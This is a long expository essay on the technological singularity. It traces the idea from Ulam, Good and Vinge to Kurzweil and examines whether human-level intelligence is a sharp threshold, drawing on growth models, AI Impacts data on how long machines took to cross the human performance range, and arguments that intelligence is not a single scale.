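# The technological singularity without a single crossover point: the threshold idea, its skeptics and their critics

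## The singularity, the intelligence explosion and four meanings of "threshold"

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that nobody can forecast what human life will be like afterwards. In most versions, the cause is machine intelligence. In the usual story, machines match human intelligence and soon far exceed it, because machines that can do everything people do can also design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good called this rapid improvement an "intelligence explosion". Popular accounts tend to treat machines matching human intelligence, the intelligence explosion and the unforecastable future as one event. They are separate claims, which different people made in different decades, and some of the dispute over the singularity arises because people attack one claim and assume that the others fail too.

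### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" first appears in this history in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as we know it could not continue. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention intelligent machines.

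Good (1962) introduced machines into the discussion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined starting with a machine that had no more mental potential than a small lizard. With a much larger budget, people could then build one that matched a human baby, and with a little more money, one that matched a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which he explained in a note as one far faster than anything before in any science. His claim was about speed and did not involve infinity. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

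The widely quoted version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

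Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design, a gap that much of the later work on the subject tries to fill. A new machine might be only slightly better than the last or better by half, and the next design might take a week or a century. Good's threshold is also odd, because the machine has to beat everyone at everything, while his reasoning uses only its ability to design machines.

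Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern meaning. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared what came next to the centre of a black hole. He was partly concerned about fiction, because he thought nobody could now write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to slow progress. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four possible routes to it: artificial intelligence, computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their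 computers, and biologists improving the brain. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann, in his view, had been thinking of ordinary progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public and changed it again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as "a future period" of very rapid change rather than a point. His evidence is long, smooth trends in technology, above all in computing, which he extrapolates through the middle of the century. More recently, some people in the industry have placed the period in the present. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

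### One word, several claims

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that writers disagree even about whether it refers to an event or a process. A shorter classification by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of machine superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain), is more useful here. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

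Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's event-horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be just as intelligent. The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

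Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Making any forecast beyond that arrival contradicts the strong form of the event horizon, and assuming that progress will keep its old pace once machines do the thinking contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

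In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the term. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, which lies between them, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers kept to the core sense and recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises. This sense also matters most for the question of thresholds, because it includes a mechanism one can examine.

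### The feedback loop

The mechanism is recursive self-improvement. People build an AI system that can do some of the work of AI research. The system finds an improvement, such as a more efficient way to train its successor, and somebody uses it to build that successor. The successor is better at research, or cheaper to run in large numbers, so it finds further improvements, which go into the next system.

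This description does not require the machine to redesign itself alone, and the loop can extend beyond software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably take over the software work first, and that loop also has the shortest delays. Automation of chip production will probably come last, with the longest delays, because it requires building new factories.

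A loop of self-improvement can continue without exploding. Yudkowsky's strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If a hundred improvements lead to ninety more, those ninety to eighty-one, and so on, the loop never quite stops, but the total never exceeds a thousand improvements. If a hundred lead instead to a hundred and ten, and the ratio holds, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

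### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether the word "singularity" fits such a process depends on the shape of its growth curve. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, contrasted two formulas. The first, 2^t with t in years, describes exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 doubles every year, reaching 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten, but it is finite at every date. The second, 1/(1 − t), describes hyperbolic growth. The quantity again starts at 1, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so it reaches 2 after half a year, 4 after three quarters and 8 after seven eighths. The doubling times (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on) add up to exactly one year, and at t = 1 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call that point a singularity.

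A growth equation that Sandberg discusses covers both cases. In it, a body of knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X^φ. If φ is 1, doubling the knowledge doubles its growth rate, so the doubling time stays fixed and growth is exponential. If φ is 2, doubling the knowledge quadruples its growth rate, which gives Walsh's hyperbola. With any φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

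A quantity can double faster and faster without becoming infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil often finds "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling times then shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so the curve stays finite at every date.

The purest example of hyperbolic growth in this literature is about computing speed. In a 1996 essay, which he later marked obsolete, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. After two years the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent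 of the intelligence explosion, since a machine can become faster without becoming cleverer. He adds that physical limits would stop either explosion short of infinity.

Walsh complains that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. He is right, and Kurzweil would not disagree, since his own chapter describes the growth rates as "still finite". *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) uses the event horizon of a black hole as its metaphor, not a point of infinity. The complaint is less damaging than it may seem, because Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. He regretted that the name had led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A hyperbolic formula can fit the data for a long time and then fail before the date when it would reach infinity, because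 some factor it leaves out becomes important.

An exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where a trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the knee's position depends on the graph's scale. If the vertical axis covers a range a thousand times larger, the knee of 2^t moves about ten years to the right, and on a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line with no knee. The hyperbola does have a special date, at its end, but the same rule governs every moment before it, so someone living at t = 0.5 crosses no threshold.

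### Four things a threshold might be

"Threshold" can mean four different things in this debate, and none of the writers above lists them together.

Human parity is the point at which a machine equals human intelligence, whether that means the average person, the most intelligent person or people working together. Vinge places the start of the singularity just past this point.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from others' work. The definition depends on the system's share of the work, regardless of the general ability of the system or the other contributors.

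Another meaning of "threshold" is the point at which returns are high enough for growth to feed itself. Yudkowsky's chain reaction passes this threshold when each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. Sandberg's exponent φ sets a stricter test, since above 1 growth not only sustains itself but also speeds up relative to its size. Economists and AI forecasters measure the returns to AI research to try to estimate where it stands.

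A discontinuity, or jump, in the historical record is a gain in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. A steep trend that continues as predicted contains no discontinuity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, but he used "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in history past which we cannot see. A smooth curve could bring about such a turning point.

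Each of the four thresholds can be crossed without the others. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred researchers working to improve a single AI system. If the system equals the best of them at every task but costs so much to run that the laboratory can afford only one copy, it has reached parity. It adds the equivalent of one more researcher, so people still do nearly all the work and progress continues much as before. Suppose instead that the system cannot write a readable paragraph, but its automated searches find three quarters of the improvements, each harder to find than the last. That is crossover, although the system is well below human level and progress never speeds up. In a third case, the system does no research, but each new version earns the money to hire more researchers, who finish the next doubling sooner. Growth then feeds itself smoothly through human labour for as long as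 there are people to hire. In the last case, one researcher finds a trick that delivers five years of expected progress in a week, after which the old pace resumes. This is a jump in the record of progress, with nothing else changed.

Two of these cases have counterparts in the models that Sandberg reviews. In the simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and passes it. People may still report a sudden leap, because they are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own and notice the rise only when it nears their level. The laboratory that grows by hiring resembles the economist Michael Kremer's model of population. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. This gives the same hyperbola without involving computers. Actual population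 growth departed from that curve in the 1970s.

### Two questions

The debate therefore contains two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether there is a sharp threshold, a date or short interval at which machine progress visibly changes character. The second is whether there will be an explosion, in which improvement feeds on itself until progress is, by Good's standard, far faster than in any science before.

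The two are easiest to confuse when discussing returns. An explosion requires returns high enough to keep the loop growing, but they don't have to reach that level on a particular day. In Kremer's equations they are high enough from the start. Even where returns do rise past the critical value, it can take many rounds before anybody could tell the difference, because the change may only be that a hundred improvements now lead to a hundred and one more instead of ninety-nine.

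People hold different combinations of views on the threshold and the explosion. Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles. Walsh reports that Kurzweil dates the singularity to around 2045, but Kurzweil gets that date by extending smooth exponential trends, which do not change character in 2045 or any other year. Walsh rejects both the threshold and the explosion. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is a special tipping point, but in 2016 he still expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years. Someone who expected one breakthrough to carry machines past every human expert, followed by slow progress, would accept the threshold and reject the explosion. A critic who shows that there is no single moment when machines overtake people therefore has a strong case against Vinge's picture but no argument against a smooth explosion.

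## Human-level intelligence as a tipping point

Popular accounts place the threshold for the singularity at human-level intelligence. The reasoning is a version of Good's that starts from a less intelligent machine. People are clever enough to design intelligent machines, and a machine only slightly better than its designers will design something slightly better than they could have, which will in turn design something better still. Machines should therefore stay near the human level only briefly.

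By this reasoning, the human level matters only because humans design the computers. Human intelligence need not be remarkable in itself. If chimpanzees designed computers, the threshold would be chimpanzee-level intelligence.

### Bostrom's prediction of a brief equality

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, predicted that human-level AI would lead quickly to AI above the human level, and that humans and machines would probably be "roughly matched" only briefly. His main reason was that computing power had been doubling every eighteen months to two years (Moore's law). If this continued once machines had reached the human level, their speed would double at least every two years, and after fourteen years they could think more than a hundred times faster than people. Better software would shorten that time. He separately discussed the possibility of machines designing their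 own successors, but with less confidence, because improvements might become harder to find once researchers had made the easy ones.

Fourteen years is short by historical standards, but too long to count as a single moment. The hardware argument also doesn't depend on the level of human intelligence. Chips that double in speed every two years do so however intelligent the software running on them is, so reaching the human level would not change the pace. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a short period of equality, but not a tipping point.

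The start of the period is also hard to date. Bostrom reported estimates of the brain's processing power from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which would take twenty years at his cautious rate. The uncertainty about when hardware reaches the human level is therefore longer than the interval he called brief.

### Walsh's anthropocentric objection

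Walsh calls it anthropocentric to treat human intelligence as a tipping point, and quotes Bostrom's prediction as an example. He leaves out Bostrom's sentences about Moore's law, which makes Bostrom sound more committed to a tipping point than he was. But many people hold the view that Walsh criticizes.

He asks which human the machine has to surpass. Intelligence runs along a wide spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human, and people cover a range of it, so "human level" is better thought of as a probability distribution than as a point. Anyone who predicts runaway growth once machines overtake us should say whether "us" means the average person or the smartest person who ever lived.

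Walsh also argues that science has repeatedly shown people to be less special than they would like to be. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin that we differ little from the apes. Walsh expects AI to show the same of human intelligence, so he sees no reason to suppose that rapid growth in intelligence begins at the human level.

Walsh considers the reply that human-level intelligence is special because humans are the only creatures on Earth that build things to amplify their own intellect, and the only ones that might design a new intelligence. That intelligence would not have to wait for reproduction and evolution. He answers that this assumes what it was supposed to prove, that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine that is intelligent enough to start an explosion. We may not be able to build such a machine. Even if we build a superhuman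 one, it may not be good enough to set off runaway growth.

It is hard to say which human a machine would have to surpass, especially because people design AI in teams and draw on much inherited knowledge. A machine might beat every individual researcher and still be worse at research than the whole field.

The argument from Copernicus and Darwin is weaker, because the Earth's position in the universe has no bearing on whether an ability starts a chain reaction once it reaches a certain level. Ordinary things can have thresholds too, as water does when it boils at a definite temperature.

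Walsh's charge of circular reasoning holds against the claim that an explosion is certain because humans are clever, but not against the conditional claim that rapid improvement will follow if people build a machine better than themselves at AI research. Walsh predicts superhuman machines, so he already grants that people are clever enough to build them. Whether a superhuman machine would be enough to start an explosion depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, not on where humans fall on a scale. Walsh also allows that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but he objects to placing it at the human level without a reason.

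### Two attempts to supply a reason

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) appeals to the Church–Turing thesis to explain why some experts consider human-level intelligence special. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless memory tape. According to the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly those functions of whole numbers that some Turing machine can compute. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal machine, and that these experts' view rests on this equivalence, not on vanity. He adds that researchers still dispute whether the thesis can be proved.

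Universality is a real threshold, but machines crossed it long ago. Ordinary general-purpose computers are universal apart from their limited memory, as were those of the 1950s. Any person who can follow written instructions carefully is also universal, however slow or unimaginative. If universality were enough to set off an intelligence explosion, it would have done so decades ago.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy is closer to Walsh than this reply suggests. He writes that nobody knows the minimum intelligence a system needs to begin recursive self-improvement. He thinks a case can be made for a level about equal to ours, but he doesn't rule out a lower one. He also suggests that our level may be too low, because humans have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He says it isn't obvious how much more intelligent than us a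 machine would have to be to do better with its own code.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a different reply to Walsh's objection, taken from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark divides life into three stages. In the first, which includes bacteria, evolution shapes both hardware and software. In the second, which includes humans, evolution still shapes the hardware, but individuals can redesign part of their own software, as a child does by going to school. An artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as capable as people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, would belong to the third stage, in which both hardware and software can be redesigned. The review suggests that this could allow unusually quick development.

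Tegmark's stages, though, describe a difference between machines and animals, not a level of intelligence. A programmer can rewrite a weak chess program as easily as a strong one, and can move either to a faster chip. Being open to redesign is a reason to expect machines to improve faster than brains, but it applies below the human level as much as above it.

### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more serious case for thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably" to the question in its title.

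Their example of a threshold is again the nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just above one, where it runs away. The underlying physics does not change. So a smooth rise in some measure of AI does not guarantee smooth consequences.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence can behave like this. The two brains have the same main parts, and humans have no special engineering module to explain why only they can travel to the moon. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, but an enormous gap in what the two species can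 do then opened quickly on the timescale of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

The comparison with chimpanzees is decent evidence that thresholds exist, but it doesn't place one at human parity. It suggests that something important changed between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the people alive today. Nearly every living adult is past that change, including people of no great ability. If machines had to cross the same threshold, they would cross it near the bottom of the human range or below it, and matching the average person or Einstein would have no further significance.

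The moon landing is also an awkward measure of what changed, because humans had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Over that time, their knowledge grew far more than their brains did. Yudkowsky had already raised this problem in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 outline of a longer paper. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees might come from humans being individually smarter, and part from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, then AI systems trained on human writing have already received much of that gain and can't receive it again. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* partly accepts this, noting that AI systems knew something of language, science and industry from the start, so these may not act as thresholds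 for them.

In a written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that AI should have fewer sharp thresholds than human evolution did, because people will fill in whatever the machines can't yet do. He thinks culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors only because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this belongs in his own model, but he took it to mean that AI might have little effect on economic output until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy.

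The comparison of brain sizes has been less useful for understanding machines than one might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. The number grew more than a thousandfold in four years, or about five quadruplings. The models became far more useful, but no single quadrupling produced a gap like the one between humans and other apes.

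Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where the thresholds are. For humans, they suggest communication, abstract concepts, or several abilities that all had to become good enough together. For AI, the missing piece might be long-term memory or the ability to build better AI. Nobody can yet calculate when intelligence will cross a threshold, as physicists could for fission. Yudkowsky had used the fission analogy in 2008, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he described how physicists in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court. They knew which number had to pass one, and by measuring the pile's activity as they added layers, they could calculate when it would.

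### How wide is the human range?

Even without a tipping point, machines might pass through the human level almost unnoticed if the range of human intelligence were narrow enough. The usual source for this idea is Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that the scale of intelligence seems in everyday life to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. He preferred a line on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, with a long stretch to the right. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this idea to forecasts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), suggesting that an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

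The main support for a narrow range is that human brains are so alike. If tiny changes separate a dull person from a genius, perhaps tiny changes would take a machine from one to the other. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explained why this doesn't follow. She imagined a yard full of identical-looking rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which can be fixed in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design effort that a fast one needs. Someone building a first car has no such design to start from, and might need two centuries to achieve the same gain.

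People of lower ability may likewise be damaged copies of a good design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so Grace would expect a spread of abilities no matter how hard the human brain is to improve. She added that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but when AI passed the level of dead humans years ago, it was not about to overtake living ones.

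This argument removes a reason for thinking that the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts, the research project on the future of AI to which Grace belongs, collects direct comparisons between people in *The range of human intelligence*. One study from 1957 found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. These figures are less decisive than they look. A hard enough test can turn a modest difference in ability into the difference between zero and full marks, and AI Impacts grants that the productivity differences may come from learning or from non-cognitive skills.

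Alexander noticed that a wide range of human intelligence would not be entirely reassuring. If humans are so far above other animals that Einstein is as far from an average person as that person is from a mouse, steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would have covered that distance rather quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the right basic design exists.

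### How long machines have taken to cross it

Tasks with dated records at both ends of the human range offer better evidence. Chess has the best records, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the Elo scale, on which a beginner scores about 800 and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. A program reached about 800 in 1957. Most people say machines overtook the best human in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But winning one match doesn't prove greater overall strength, so AI Impacts chose 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and the best human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Both dates are reasonable, and they are nine years apart even though chess has fixed rules and a single rating scale.

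AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, covered the board game Go, and Rick Korzekwa (2020) covered the computer strategy game StarCraft. A summary page by AI Impacts (2020) gives a figure for English draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covered image recognition, using a test in which people or programs sort photographs into categories. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covered diagnosing an eye disease from images.

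| Task | Starting level | Finishing level | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Best human player (2017) | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
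| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |

Programs took decades to cross the human range in all four games, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the range is narrow. The chess ratings also allow a rough check on whether progress changed pace once programs passed the best human. The best program gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and July 2020, when the best rating was 3,558, so the pace barely changed. The early ratings are unreliable, and the comparison doesn't test for a feedback loop, because chess programs do not write better chess programs. It does suggest that reaching the human level has no special effect on progress when people are doing the improving.

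Progress in computer Go can accurately be described as either slow or sudden, depending on the endpoints chosen. Alexander notes in his post that, as late as September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Machines took more than thirty years to cross the whole range of human skill, but only about six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the strongest.

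Practice also widens the range of human ability. Thousands of people devote their lives to chess, so the gap between beginner and champion reflects years of study as well as any difference in talent. Hardly anyone practises sorting ImageNet photographs. AI Impacts set the untrained level by testing five people, whose median error rate was 19 per cent. For the trained level, it used the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. That annotator's error rate was 5.1 per cent. A program beat the untrained level in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and one beat the trained level in 2015, with 4.5 per cent. Programs may have crossed the human range in only three years partly because nobody had trained at the task as chess champions do. AI Impacts allows that general intelligence may also behave differently from board games, because training may matter less to it.

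An average score can also hide very uneven abilities. When Microsoft announced in 2015 that its researchers had reached a milestone on ImageNet, it reported that their system still made errors on images that people find trivial. Such a system could distinguish breeds of sheep better than people can, but was less reliable at telling a sheep from a cow. Alexander thought that machines might seem to linger in the human range because they are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, so their total score falls in between. He still found it surprising that the total fell within the human range so often.

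More recent systems have improved faster and across a much wider range of tasks. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 but could answer questions fluently by early 2023. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

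AI systems went from barely coherent text to olympiad medals in six years, which is much faster than they crossed the human range in chess but far slower than overnight. There was also no obvious jump in the record. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that length has grown roughly exponentially for several years.

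In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He also pointed out that this progress had so far taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's models of 2024.

People made most of the improvements behind nearly all these crossings, and AI Impacts warns that past rates of progress would be a poorer guide if improvements started to come from another source. A machine that improved itself might cross the range of human ability much faster, even if that range is as wide as the chess records suggest.

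## Is intelligence one scale?

A machine can overtake people at a single moment only if intelligence, like height, can be measured on a single scale. A girl who was once shorter than her mother and is now taller must at some point have been exactly as tall. With two abilities, there need not be such a moment. Suppose a machine has half the human level of one ability and twice the human level of another. A year later, it has 1.1 times the human level of the first and five times that of the second. It now exceeds us in both abilities, but it was never equal to us in both at once.

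A profile of many abilities therefore has many crossing dates. Machines passed people at arithmetic generations ago, at chess in 1997 or 2006, and at Go in about 2017. A single date could be the first crossing or the last. The first is long past and not very interesting. The last comes close to the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires a list of domains but no weighting of them, because a system that is ahead in every domain is ahead however they are weighted. Human parity does require a weighting, since a machine that is ahead in some domains and behind in others is our equal overall only if somebody decides how much of one ability makes up for a lack of another.

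### The case against a ladder

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, gave an early version of this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He compared the usual graph of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to mammals and mammals to us. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expected a growing variety of machine minds, like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, rather than a runaway climb. That prediction doesn't follow from his conclusion. Even if minds can't be ranked on one scale, a machine that is good at designing machines could still start Good's feedback loop, however bad it is at other tasks.

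The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since made the case in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one scale. The model places narrow AI below humans, artificial general intelligence about level with them, and superintelligence above. Anyone who graphs intelligence growing exponentially over time relies on this model, because the vertical axis has to be a single scale of intelligence, though the model itself implies nothing about the speed of growth.

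They have three complaints about "human level" as a mark on that axis. It shifts, because people once considered chess a peak of intellect but stopped when machines mastered it. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. One could list every type of task, give each a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the scores with a formula. But if this Model X gave the system an intelligence of 3.56, a Model Y with different weights would be about as plausible and give a very different answer. The standard is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard instead. People learn languages easily and reason badly about abstract propositions, so a system judged by a human standard will tend to gain credit for language skills and lose little for poor abstract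 reasoning. Walsh objected to placing a tipping point at the human level, whereas these complaints are about using that level as a measure at all.

A deeper worry is that there may be no single quantity to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. This ability comes in degrees, but there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. Humans succeed in a small share of them and do badly in the deep sea, in midair and at calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A language model on a server in the desert without power also does badly, but it would be unfair to judge its intelligence by that.

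This argument is strongest for systems that are close together. Any sensible weighting puts a person above a mouse, just as China is bigger than Luxembourg by land, population or wealth. The choice of weights changes the ranking only when each side leads on something important. Machines and people are in that position for as long as the crossing is in question, so the location of any crossing point depends on the weights chosen.

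Chilson and Schwitzgebel built on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. Her essay "The Global Brain Argument" describes "savant" systems, including chatbots, which far exceed people in some respects and fall well short of them in others. Chatbots are much more general than a chess program, but they have gaps that a normal adult does not. A machine that behaved just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks would meet what Schneider calls the strict standard of artificial general intelligence. For a chatbot to meet that standard, engineers would have to remove some of its abilities as well as add others, and they have little reason to do so. She warns that people who expect humanlike AI to signal that superintelligence is near may be caught unprepared.

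Someone who believes in a single scale could accept all of that. Climbers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark, and a machine could likewise pass through the human level overall without ever resembling a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this comparison but deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They call the intelligence of machines "strange" and ours "familiar", words that describe how much a mind resembles our own rather than how it ranks.

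### Averaging an uneven profile

If a system scores 4, 1.5 and 0.1 on three abilities, where 1 is the human level, its overall rating depends on how the scores are combined. Their arithmetic mean is (4 + 1.5 + 0.1)/3, or 1.87, which is well above the human level. Their geometric mean, the cube root of 4 × 1.5 × 0.1, is 0.84, which is slightly below it. Their minimum is 0.1, which is far below it.

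The choice of rule also moves the date of parity. If all three abilities double every year, the same machine crosses the human level at three different times:

| Averaging rule | Score today | When the score equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.87 | 11 months ago |
| Geometric mean | 0.84 | 3 months from now |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 3 years and 4 months from now |

These dates are more than four years apart, though the machine's progress is perfectly regular. By the last date, its best ability is forty times the human level.

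Each rule suits some kind of work. If an office has three separate piles of tasks, one for each ability, strength on one pile can make up for weakness on another, and something like the arithmetic mean fits. If every task needs all three abilities in turn, the weakest ability limits performance. Since the right rule depends on the work, there is no obvious rule for measuring intelligence in general.

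In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed that an artificial general intelligence should match a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. They took ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, scored each out of ten and added up the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with no points for storing long-term memories.

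Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that adding the points lets excellence in one ability hide total failure in another. He recalculated the scores with a series of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent by the arithmetic mean, 16 per cent by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. Because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, he calculated the 16 per cent by replacing the zero with one in a million. If he had used one in a hundred, the result would have been about 39 per cent.

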